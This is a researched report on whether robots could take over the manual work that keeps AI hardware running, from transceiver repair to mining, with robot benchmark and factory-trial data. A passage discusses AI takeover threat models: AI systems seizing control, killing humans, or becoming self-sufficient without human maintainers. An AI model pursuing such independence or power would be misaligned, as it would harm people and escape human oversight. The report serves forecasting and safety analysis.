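# Can robots do the manual work that keeps AI hardware running?

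## What AI hardware needs from human workers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on physical equipment that people build, power, repair and replace, doing much of the work by hand. The computers sit in data centers, which depend on power plants and grids, cooling machinery, communication networks, chip factories ("fabs"), mines, and the ships and trucks that connect them. "Compute infrastructure" below means all of this. Robots already do part of the work, and engineers are trying to get them to do more. Whether robots could ever do all of it depends partly on progress in AI and partly on motors, grippers and spare parts.

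### From a dead link to a mine

Data centers contain so many optical links, the fiber connections between machines, that some are always failing. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians at Microsoft handle these failures. Each end of the fiber has a transceiver, a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. When a link dies or starts to "flap" (alternate between working and failing), software detects the fault and opens a repair ticket, and a technician goes to the rack. The technician pulls the transceiver out, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. This restarts the module and may improve the electrical contact, and it fixes the link surprisingly often.

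If the same link soon fails again, the technician separates the fiber from the transceiver and cleans both. Dirt on the end of a fiber is a common cause of flapping, but it is hard to diagnose because its effect can come and go with temperature, humidity and vibration. A link that carries 800 gigabits a second may have eight fibers in one connector, and the technician has to inspect every one. If cleaning doesn't fix the link, the technician replaces the transceiver. If that fails, someone has to lay a new cable in the channels beside and above the racks. The last resort is to replace the network card or the switch.

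Repairs usually take days, though technicians get to urgent cases within hours. The delay is expensive in a cluster of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, because a single dead link can put a large part of the cluster out of use, and a spare for every link would cost too much. A repair sometimes also causes a new fault, because moving one cable can disturb the signal in its neighbors.

Somebody drove the new transceiver from a factory, and somebody stocked it on a shelf. Its chips came from a fab. The switch it plugs into needs constant electricity, and so needs plant operators and line crews. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses other workers the hardware depends on. Lee mentioned people who climb telephone poles to replace fiber or work through crawl spaces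 to connect it. He also pointed out that if a product needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Chip making also needs high-purity quartz, which comes from a few specialized mines.

Some of these workers' knowledge is tacit, meaning that people pass it on through practice and never write it down. Lee guessed that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Lee's reason was that thousands of people in Taiwan each know what settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them, but Lee admitted to knowing too little about the industry to hold a strong view. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI systems on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and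 error.

It is hard to say where the supply chain for AI hardware ends, since a mine needs electricity and a power plant needs chips and copper. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked how anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy when many suppliers far upstream have little reason to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do thousands of small jobs that nobody would build a special machine for.

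### How many people do this work

Official statistics do not separate workers who serve AI from those who serve everyone else, but they show the size of the main industries. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Utilities* lists 420,600 American jobs in electric power generation, transmission and distribution in 2025. That is down from 550,200 in 1990, though the number has risen every year since 2021. Semiconductor manufacturing had 194,200 jobs in 2025, down from 293,400 in 2001, according to the bureau's *Employment for Manufacturing*. Mining other than oil and gas had 189,600 jobs in September 2026, according to the bureau's *All Employees, Mining (Except Oil and Gas)*.

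Data center workers are harder to count. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) reports 501,000 in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computing Infrastructure Providers*, which also includes web hosting and data processing firms, reports 466,100 in May 2026. Most of these people probably never touch a server. The industry profile in the bureau's *Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services* lists programmers and systems analysts among its occupations. It also shows nearly 56,000 private workplaces in early 2025, averaging about nine workers each, which suggests small software and hosting offices more than large data centers. The Census figure is close enough to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that it probably covers much the same broad industry.

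The four industries account for about 1.27 million American jobs. That total overstates the labor behind AI in some ways, because most of the electricity goes to homes, shops and factories, many of the chips go into cars and phones, and the mining figure includes coal and gravel. But it also leaves out truck drivers, construction crews, the makers of fab equipment, and everyone abroad, including the staff of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, whose fabs Cotra describes as the bottleneck for AI chips.

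The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy workers worldwide in 2024. Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast* reported that 22.6 million of them worked in electricity generation, grids and storage. The agency's count appears to include people who manufacture equipment such as wind turbines, so it is not directly comparable with the American one. Over half of energy workers are in what the IEA calls applied technical roles, such as electricians, pipefitters and power-line workers, compared with a quarter of workers in the economy as a whole. The agency found that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for these workers, because their tasks are mostly manual. Many of them are also close to retirement, and two of every three people the energy industry hires between now and 2035 will replace someone who has left.

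### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a January post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines a milestone for AI systems. A self-sufficient AI is a set of AI systems, together with their physical infrastructure, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industries that produce and power them, and the robots that build and maintain those industries.

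Under this definition, an AI that could run every power plant through robots would not be self-sufficient if companies still left the job to people. Cotra expects companies to automate quickly once they can, so the delay would be short. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how badly the remaining people are needed. She thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

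In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra introduced a term for the weakest version of such independence, calling machines "adequate" in an industry once they can produce anything there without people, however slowly. Farm machinery is nowhere near adequate. Tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but they would produce nothing without people to run them.

AI hardware's need for human workers comes up in arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The research group AI Impacts argued that an AI with long-term goals that killed everyone too early would also destroy the system that keeps it running. A study by the think tank RAND, which The Sociable reported on, listed the ability to operate without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. AI systems may not need that ability to seize control, however.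 Cotra thinks they could plausibly hold power while people still did key physical jobs for them.

Cotra's definition contains three thresholds, and a given set of robots might pass one and fail the next.

The lowest threshold is keeping existing machines running. Robots that met it could reseat a transceiver, change a pump seal or repair a fallen power line, as long as the spare parts lasted.

Hardware that wears out also has to be replaced. AI Impacts estimated that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. If a data center company has a million GPUs with ages spread evenly, between about 143,000 and 200,000 wear out each year, and somebody has to make that many replacements, which requires fabs and mines. Pumps, transformers and the robots themselves also wear out, at different rates.

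The highest threshold is growth. At first, an AI could create more copies of itself on the same hardware by making its software more efficient. Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which more copies would require more quartz and chips, new buildings and power sources, and eventually new science to get around shortages.

Cotra counts an AI as self-sufficient only if it can grow. To outlast its makers without growing, an AI would need to reach the replacement threshold. An AI that could only do upkeep would have some years before its chips failed, perhaps longer if it switched most of them off and kept them as spares.

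### Robots and how to judge them

Three kinds of robot could take over manual work. A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or wheels. A mobile robot moves itself around, like a self-driving mine truck, a wheeled cart or a four-legged inspection machine. An industrial robot, usually an arm fixed in place, does set tasks on a production line. Humanoids get most of the attention because buildings and tools already suit the human body. But for many jobs a simpler machine is cheaper and lasts longer. Hong and colleagues expect small specialized robots to do better than humanoids inside data centers.

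The most important measures of a robot for this work are dexterity, reliability and autonomy. Dexterity is the ability to grasp, orient, insert, turn and join objects with controlled force. People can easily misjudge it from videos. Lee notes that a robot can dance fairly easily but has difficulty picking something up without crushing it, because it has to apply the right amount of force.

Reliability has two sides. One is the success rate, the share of attempts at a task that a robot completes correctly. Success rates multiply over a sequence of steps. If a robot has to reach a transceiver, unplug it, clean it, inspect it and plug it back in, and manages each step 95% of the time independently of the others, it completes the whole job only about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). The other side is how long the robot itself lasts. Engineers measure this as mean time between failures,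 the average number of operating hours before a machine breaks down. Together with repair time it determines availability, the share of time a machine is fit for work:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

A robot that runs for 90 hours between breakdowns and takes 10 hours to repair is available 90% of the time. At present, a person does the repair. If no person or other robot could do it, the robot would stop working permanently after its first serious breakdown.

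Autonomy is how much a robot does without human help. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. An intervention is any time a person has to help, correct or restart the robot, and a robot that needs one every hour still needs somebody nearby. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. This can keep a worker out of a dangerous place, but the job still depends on the worker's skill and judgment. An AI without human workers could use a teleoperated robot only if the AI could control it itself.

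Hong and colleagues adapted a scale of autonomy for data centers from the one that engineers use for self-driving cars. It has five levels:

| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Technicians do everything by hand. | A technician pulls out a transceiver and pushes it back in. |
| 1: operator assistance | Technicians operate machines that help them. | A technician puts a dirty fiber connector into a machine that cleans it. |
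| 2: partial automation | Robots do particular tasks under supervision or by teleoperation. | A robot arm reseats a transceiver while a technician watches. |
| 3: high automation | Robots do whole jobs from start to finish with limited supervision. | Robots unplug, clean, inspect and refit a transceiver, and call a person only if the inspection fails. |
| 4: full automation | Robots do every repair without human supervision. | Robots also lay new cable and replace dead switches, and no technician enters the hall. |

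One building can be at several levels at once. For example, robots might clean connectors at level 3 while people lay cable at level 0. Even a building at level 4 isn't self-sufficient, because the level covers only repairs, and people elsewhere could still be making the spare parts and fixing the robots. Hong and colleagues wrote the scale for data centers only. This report also applies it to power plants, mines and fabs, where it fits less well, since a mine or a fab has to produce something as well as stay in repair.

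## How well robots handle objects and unfamiliar tasks

In many of the newest robots, one AI model reads the instruction for a manual job and plans the steps. A second, called a vision-language-action model, turns each step into movements, and the robot's motors, hands and sensors carry them out. The job can go wrong at any of these stages.

### From instruction to movement

Google DeepMind released a system of this kind, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it controlling Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. When told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Longer jobs also need the planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"). It works out the steps, passes them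 to the vision-language-action model, uses the cameras to check whether each step worked, and has the step repeated if it didn't. Parada says such jobs can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

A planner can fail by misjudging progress. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model identifies key moments in a video with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. An error of about a second rarely matters when a robot puts a box on a shelf, but a plug that looks seated may be a millimeter short of making contact, and a planner that judges only by the picture would go on to the next step.

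The vision-language-action model can fail even when the plan is right. The hand may arrive slightly off target, close too early, or meet an object unlike anything in the training data. Parada acknowledges that the movements are also slow. The robot's body also causes errors because fingers slip, joints have some play, and a hand often blocks the camera's view of the object it is holding.

### Light bulbs, bags and car parts

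Gemini Robotics 2's success with a five-fingered hand varied widely by task. The hand, called SharpaWave, has 22 degrees of freedom, meaning it can move in 22 independent ways. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but succeeded in only 36% when screwing one in. It tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts, sealed a ziplock bag in 40% and completed a dustpan task in 32%.

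The gap between the two bulb tasks probably comes from the screw thread. A bulb already in its socket stays aligned while the robot unscrews it. To screw one in, the robot has to line up two threads it can't see and start turning without crossing them. Most repairs involve both kinds of work, since a technician who takes a pump apart also has to put it back together. These results suggest that reassembly is the harder half.

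The same model scored higher with two-fingered grippers than with the five-fingered hand, but the tasks were different, so the scores don't show how the two would compare on the same job. On a Franka Duo, a pair of arms with these grippers, it reached 74.2% at general picking and placing, 78.9% at sorting assorted tools into kits and 89.6% at precise insertion, the closest of these tasks to plugging in a connector. Posture also mattered. With another make of hand, Apollo 2 picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from a table 68.4% of the time, but from the floor only 45.7%.

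Google DeepMind followed this in November 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it tested on more than 200 tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The robots often succeeded at some tasks that the earlier model had always failed.

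| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brushing litter into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The results in the table aren't directly comparable with those from July. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on its dustpan task in July, while the earlier model in the table scored zero on a similar task, so the model, the robot or the task must have been different.

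Google DeepMind also added a way to correct the robot's movements as they happen so that it avoids hazards. The rate at which robots safely finished a task near obstacles rose by 33%. A similar method would be useful inside a crowded server rack.

The new model was also tested in working car factories. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes how Apollo 2 robots moved loose metal brackets from bins into containers at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots had to pick the brackets in the order that the cars on the line needed them. The planning model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96% of the time. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model markedly,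 and that it lost little of that performance on the production line.

Google DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not report how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran, all of which a factory manager would want to know. The number of attempts matters because a success rate based on few attempts is imprecise. A robot that got 24 brackets right out of 25 would score 96%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 right out of 1,000, the range would narrow to roughly 95% to 97%. Brackets are also relatively easy to handle, since they are rigid, don't have to fit tightly into anything, and can be dropped with little harm.

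### Language models at the controls

In the second half of 2026, general-purpose language models became surprisingly good at controlling robots directly by writing and running code. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, called the painting it produced after five tries "astonishingly good."

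The testing firm Artificial Analysis tested a set of these models more systematically in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model got five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting, layout and task details, such as which melody to play or which shelf to fill.

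OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt to play a melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus and fit a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought to it. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

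Nearly all the models failed at dishes and laundry. Across all the models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Loading laundry can be harder for a robot than fitting a part onto a cart, because the part is rigid and its place is known, while a heap of clothes changes shape whenever the robot touches it. This is so even though fitting the part sounds more technical.

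Results on real robots are better evidence than simulations, because simulated joints don't wear out and simulators only approximate friction and contact. XDOF, a robotics company, runs a test called Ember-0 in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks thirty times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). With 480 attempts in a full round, that increase is too large to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done in this test before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

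Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many such tests into one index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models highest, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. The index measures progress by the odds that the leading model outscores π0, a robot model that led in October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. On precision tasks, the leader's odds showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, then rose 21-fold in the next three months.

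Part of the gain comes from better coding, because models that write better programs usually control robots better. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher on the index than its coding ability predicts. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of winning, so Astra's odds are about nine times what its coding ability alone would give it. Playground believes AI companies have started training their models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm this.

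Robots still fail at most of the hardest tasks. On one benchmark that uses real robots, the top language model fully finished one in ten of the most difficult tasks, taking about 30 minutes and $115 in computing charges for each one it completed. For a dead link that now waits days for a technician, the failure rate would matter much more than the half hour. Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September held for another year, the top model would finish about nine in ten of these tasks, in three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection is based on only three months of progress, but even the slower one would more than double the success rate.

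Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website, describes two other limits. There is a long delay between commands while the model thinks and its answer travels over the internet. Language models may also be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most in safety-critical work. The post says engineers can probably overcome both problems.

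### Learning an unfamiliar job

Many repair jobs come up rarely, so it matters how much preparation a robot needs for each new one. Vision-language-action models usually learn from demonstrations. A person teleoperates the robot through the task, often hundreds of times, and engineers train the model on the recordings. The number of demonstrations needed seems to be falling. Parada says a smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to an unfamiliar pair of arms in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

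Collecting demonstrations is worth the effort for a job that thousands of robots will repeat every day, but much less so for a valve that sticks once in ten years at one power station. If no people were left to give demonstrations, an AI would have to teleoperate the robot itself or learn in some other way.

One option is for robots to practice in simulation. While developing Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to build realistic simulated scenes from camera images and generate thousands of practice runs in them. DeepMind also used Argon to review videos of failed attempts, suggest causes, and test fixes in simulation and on real robots.

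Language models may need even less preparation. In the Artificial Analysis test, they had no demonstrations from a teleoperator, only five tries and their own notes. Astra was still perfect at several tasks in rooms where it had not practiced. This is closer to how a technician deals with an unfamiliar machine. It is harder to say whether it works for a seized bolt or a broken connector, because a failed practice attempt on real equipment can break something.

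### Why contact is hard

Robots do best at picking up a rigid object and putting it down somewhere. 量子位 notes that success rates drop when a task involves complicated contact, tools or flexible objects. Much of the work of maintaining machinery involves these.

Part of the difficulty is force. A robot arm that holds its position firmly behaves like a stiff spring, and if something blocks it, it pushes:

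force = stiffness × position error

If a robot arm has a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimeter and its camera misjudges the position of a socket by 2 millimeters, the arm presses against the rim with 40 newtons. That is about the weight of a four-kilogram object, and it could easily damage a small optical connector. Engineers can program the arm to give way more easily, but an arm that is too soft can't push a tight plug all the way in. The robot therefore has to press gently while it searches for the hole, detect when it has found it, and then push firmly.

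People detect that moment largely by touch. They feel the edge of the socket, tilt the plug a little, and feel or hear the click. A robot that relies on cameras often loses sight of the plug just then because its fingers are in the way. In real equipment, the socket may also be behind a panel or other cables.

Cables are also awkward because they can bend into countless shapes. Once a robot knows a rigid part's position and orientation, it can predict where every point on the part will go. Pulling one end of a cable may move the other end or tighten a loop out of view, and how the cable moves depends on its stiffness and what it rubs against.

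Robots have made more progress with insertion than with cables or threaded parts. *HuGe* (2026), a paper on training humanoids, lists connector insertion and small-part assembly among the tasks that fixed-base robot arms can now do by themselves, and the 89.6% for precise insertion with grippers is consistent with this. The nearest figure for threaded parts is the 36% for screwing in a bulb. The knots, bags and bows are the nearest results for cables, but none of them involves a long cable in a crowded channel, as replacing a fiber would.

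### Do robots need a sense of touch?

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the companies building humanoids are training them on the wrong data. Brooks is a retired MIT professor who cofounded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He points out that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, but developers mostly train their robots on videos of people working and recordings of movement. These show where the hands and objects went but contain almost nothing about pressure or slipping, and collecting more of the same data won't supply that information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking."

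One reply is that cameras are enough for more tasks than roboticists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks for humanoids says he had thought a robot would need to sense force to put a key in a lock or spread peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only vision. "You just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works," he concluded.

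Force often has visible effects. A key that meets resistance stops moving, and a knife bends slightly against the bread. With enough examples, a model can learn to respond to such signs without measuring the force itself. Brooks's argument therefore seems too strong if it means that a robot without touch can't learn delicate work at all. The November results from Google DeepMind and XDOF, which involved bows and knots, are also evidence against that claim.

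Vision can replace touch only where the robot can see what it is handling, and a keyhole in the front of a door is much easier to see than a socket at the back of a rack. Current robots are also much worse than people at manual tasks that most adults find trivial. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity," but the model folded trousers successfully in only 40% of attempts.

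Developers can also give robots a sense of touch. *FM-VLA* (2026) proposes a vision-language-action model with a force-based memory for tasks that involve a lot of contact. If such designs work well, they would partly vindicate Brooks by showing that touch was worth adding, but they would also remove the obstacle. Brooks's claim was about today's humanoids, and in the same essay he predicts plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, though they will look like neither today's machines nor people.

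### Bodies or brains

The argument about touch is part of a broader dispute over whether robots are held back more by their bodies (the motors, hands and sensors) or by the software that controls them. The answer affects how quickly robots could take over manual work, because better software can be sent to every existing robot in a day, while better hands have to be manufactured.

Teleoperation can show whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a person can do a job through the robot's cameras and grippers, the body is good enough for that job and the software is what's missing. Physical Intelligence's training method requires an operator to complete the key task with the robot many times before the model can learn it, so the body must already be adequate for any task that robots learn from teleoperation.

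The speed of recent progress also suggests that software has limited robots more than hardware has. XDOF's success rate doubled in two months as one language model replaced another, which is too fast for better motors to be the likely cause. Language models now lead the rankings for robot control. Samuel Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?* quotes Brooks as saying that "language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." That now looks wrong, although today's models also handle images and code, and may have been trained on robots in particular.

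The argument that robots are limited by their bodies is stronger for cost and delicate work. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's explanation of why robots won't get cheaper the way computer chips did. Engineers could keep shrinking the parts of a chip because a smaller part can still process the same information. But a robot that lifts a 20-kilogram pump needs enough metal and motor power to carry that weight, however good its software is. Brooks guesses that today's robots are perhaps four times larger than they need to be, which would allow prices to fall to about a quarter of their current level, but no further.

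Teleoperation can also reveal the limits of a robot's hardware. If skilled operators can easily do a job with their own hands but keep failing at it through a robot, the problem is in the robot's hands, its sensors or its link to the operator, and a better model may not fix it. Teleoperating robots to handle threaded fittings, hard-to-reach connectors and long cable runs would be a better test of maintenance work than more household chores.

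## How often robots fail or need human help

A technician who misses a socket tries again. It matters a lot whether a robot can do the same, because a repair has many steps and any of them can go wrong.

### Errors and second attempts

Apollo 2 reached a 96% success rate with brackets at Mercedes-Benz. A robot that succeeded at that rate on each step of a 20-step job would finish the job 44% of the time (0.96 to the 20th power) if a single failure ended it. At 99% per step, it would finish 82% of the time.

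Now suppose the robot can notice most failures and try again. Let s be the success rate of one attempt, and d the share of failures that do lasting damage, such as a bent pin or a stripped thread. The robot notices and undoes all the others. Each attempt ends in success (probability s), in lasting damage (probability (1 − s)d) or in another attempt. Since another attempt only takes the robot back to the start, its chance of succeeding in the end is:

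eventual success = s ÷ (s + (1 − s)d)

With s = 0.96 and d = 0.1, the robot eventually completes 99.6% of steps and 92% of jobs. It finishes more jobs than a robot that gets 99% of steps right but can't recover from errors, so noticing and undoing errors can matter more than the first-try success rate. Recovery helps less if errors do more damage. With d = 0.5, the robot would finish 66% of jobs.

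The formula assumes that every retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is too optimistic if the part itself is faulty. Turyshev (2026) allows for this in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, a design study of robots that would maintain data centers in space. In that study, a robot that fails tries again, then changes its tool, then hands the job to another robot. If each of these four attempts independently had a 4% chance of failing, all four would fail in about three jobs per million. But if a tenth of first failures came from a problem that defeats every later attempt, such as a deformed connector, about four jobs per thousand would fail. Turyshev concludes that a second way to reach or release a part is more useful than extra retries of the same kind.

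Robots can also get better at detecting their own failures. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures automatically and lets a person share control of the robot. After two rounds of retraining, the rate at which people had to intervene fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, a rival system. But ARMADA needed more help than Sirius at first, and it learned from people's corrections.

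Even a low failure rate would leave many maintenance jobs unfinished in a large data center. Turyshev expects about 400 standard maintenance jobs a year for each megawatt of computing, which comes to 400,000 for a one-gigawatt data center. If robots completed 99% of them after all their retries, 4,000 a year would be left, or about 11 a day. If they completed 99.99%, 40 a year would be left.

### Breakdowns and the work of repairing robots

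Robots also break down. A robot's availability is M ÷ (M + T), where M is the mean time between failures and T is the time out of service after each failure, including the wait for a spare part and for somebody to fit it. A robot with an M of 1,500 hours is available 99.6% of the time if each breakdown lasts six hours, but only 82% of the time if it has to wait two weeks for a new motor each time.

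Availability depends only on the ratio of time out of service (T) to time between failures (M), so halving T helps exactly as much as doubling M. Two engineers at Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, rank faster repair above preventing failures (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*). That ranking makes sense for a company with technicians on call. Without people, other robots would have to do the repairs, and the hours those robots spent on repairs would matter too.

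Suppose each repair takes R robot-hours. A fleet has one breakdown for every M hours that its robots operate, so:

share of operating hours spent repairing robots = R ÷ M

The rest of the fleet's time is free for other work. Once R reaches M, no time is left, and the fleet can't sustain itself. The table gives the share for some assumed values.

| Mean time between failures (M) | Repair takes 6 robot-hours | Repair takes 20 robot-hours |
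|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 10% | 33% |
| 1,500 hours | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Turyshev allows 8 to 20 hours to replace a major robot unit or set of joints, so the right-hand column is not extreme. Even in that column, robots that ran for 1,500 hours between failures would spend little of their time repairing one another.

That calculation assumes robots can do every repair. If they can't fix a share u of breakdowns, each robot lasts M ÷ u operating hours on average before it is lost for good. With an M of 1,500 hours and 5% of breakdowns beyond repair, that is 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years of nonstop work. With an M of 60 hours, it is 1,200 hours, or 50 days.

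### Records from factories and warehouses

Robot makers have published results from several long runs on real production lines. They measured nearly all of these results themselves, and the tasks were mostly loading and carrying.

In a trial that Xiaomi reported in March 2026, its humanoids spent three hours in the company's car factory taking nuts from a feeder and placing them in a fixture, where a machine tightened them. Robotics & Automation News (2026) gives the success rate as 90.2%, at the line's pace of 76 seconds per cycle. With one attempt per cycle, that would be a failure about every 13 minutes. The grooves inside the nut, small differences in grip and the pull of a magnetic pin could all misalign the nut.

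By July, Xiaomi had raised the rate to 98%, one percentage point below human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). At the same pace, the robots would fail about once an hour. But Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that Xiaomi did not say how fast the robots worked, how many parts they handled or how much they did without help. The robots succeeded 90% of the time at two newer tasks, sorting console panels and folding parts bins.

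The Chinese company AGIBOT has reported higher rates over longer periods. Its G2 robots put tablet computers into test equipment at a Longcheer Technology factory in Nanchang, then sort the good tablets from the faulty ones. AGIBOT (2026) announced in April that the robots had run for more than 140 hours in total, with less than 4% of the time lost to stoppages. The company's website gives their success rate as over 99%, but the version of the announcement distributed by the Australian news agency AAP gives it as "over 99.9%." At the robots' top speed of 310 tablets an hour, a 99% success rate means about three failures an hour, and 99.9% means about one every three hours.

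In June the company livestreamed the robots at work for six days. AGIBOT (2026) reported 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, which implies six or seven failures. Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* gives the robots' hours as 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which fits the 64 hours much better than the claim in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) that eight robots worked around the clock. On the 8-to-7 schedule, technicians could have serviced the robots during the 13 hours off each night. AGIBOT did not say how often people had to step in during the day.

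Figure AI's robots have a longer record at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they placed sheet-metal parts in a welding fixture. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 parts over 11 months. BMW Group confirmed that the robots had supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. For accuracy and interventions, Figure published only its targets, which were to load parts correctly in over 99% of cycles and to need no interventions in a shift. However, the *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, a list of deployments from the market research firm New Market Pitch, records the accuracy target as achieved.

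Figure's next model, Figure 03, sorted packages on a livestream in May 2026. Particle News' *Figure AI says F03 humanoids completed 200-hour sorting run* reports a total of about 250,000 packages in 200 hours, with no reported hardware failures. The robots occasionally paused for errors, according to OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026). At their reported speed of 2.6 to 2.83 seconds per package, sorting 250,000 packages one after another would take 181 to 197 hours, so the robots probably took turns at one station, in which case none of them ran for close to 200 hours.

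Digit has by far the most operating time, with more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Its work is simple and sometimes slow. According to The Robot Report, Digits moved more than 100,000 plastic bins for the logistics company GXO in 2025, an average of about 270 a day.

### Breakdown rates

New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Milestone Tracker (2026)* found no published mean time between failures for any humanoid. Agility could calculate one for Digit by dividing its 65,000 hours by the number of breakdowns, but it hasn't published that number.

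Agility's prices give a rough idea of the upkeep. A customer who buys a Digit pays about $200,000, plus $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five years that Agility assumes a robot will last, those fees total $180,000, almost the price of a second robot. The fees include software, so physical repairs could cost much less.

A run without breakdowns is weak evidence of reliability unless it is very long. If failures happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures. That chance falls to 5% when t is three times M. Figure's 200 hours are therefore good evidence that M is above about 67 hours, but not that it is anywhere near 1,500 hours, which would take about 4,500 hours without a failure.

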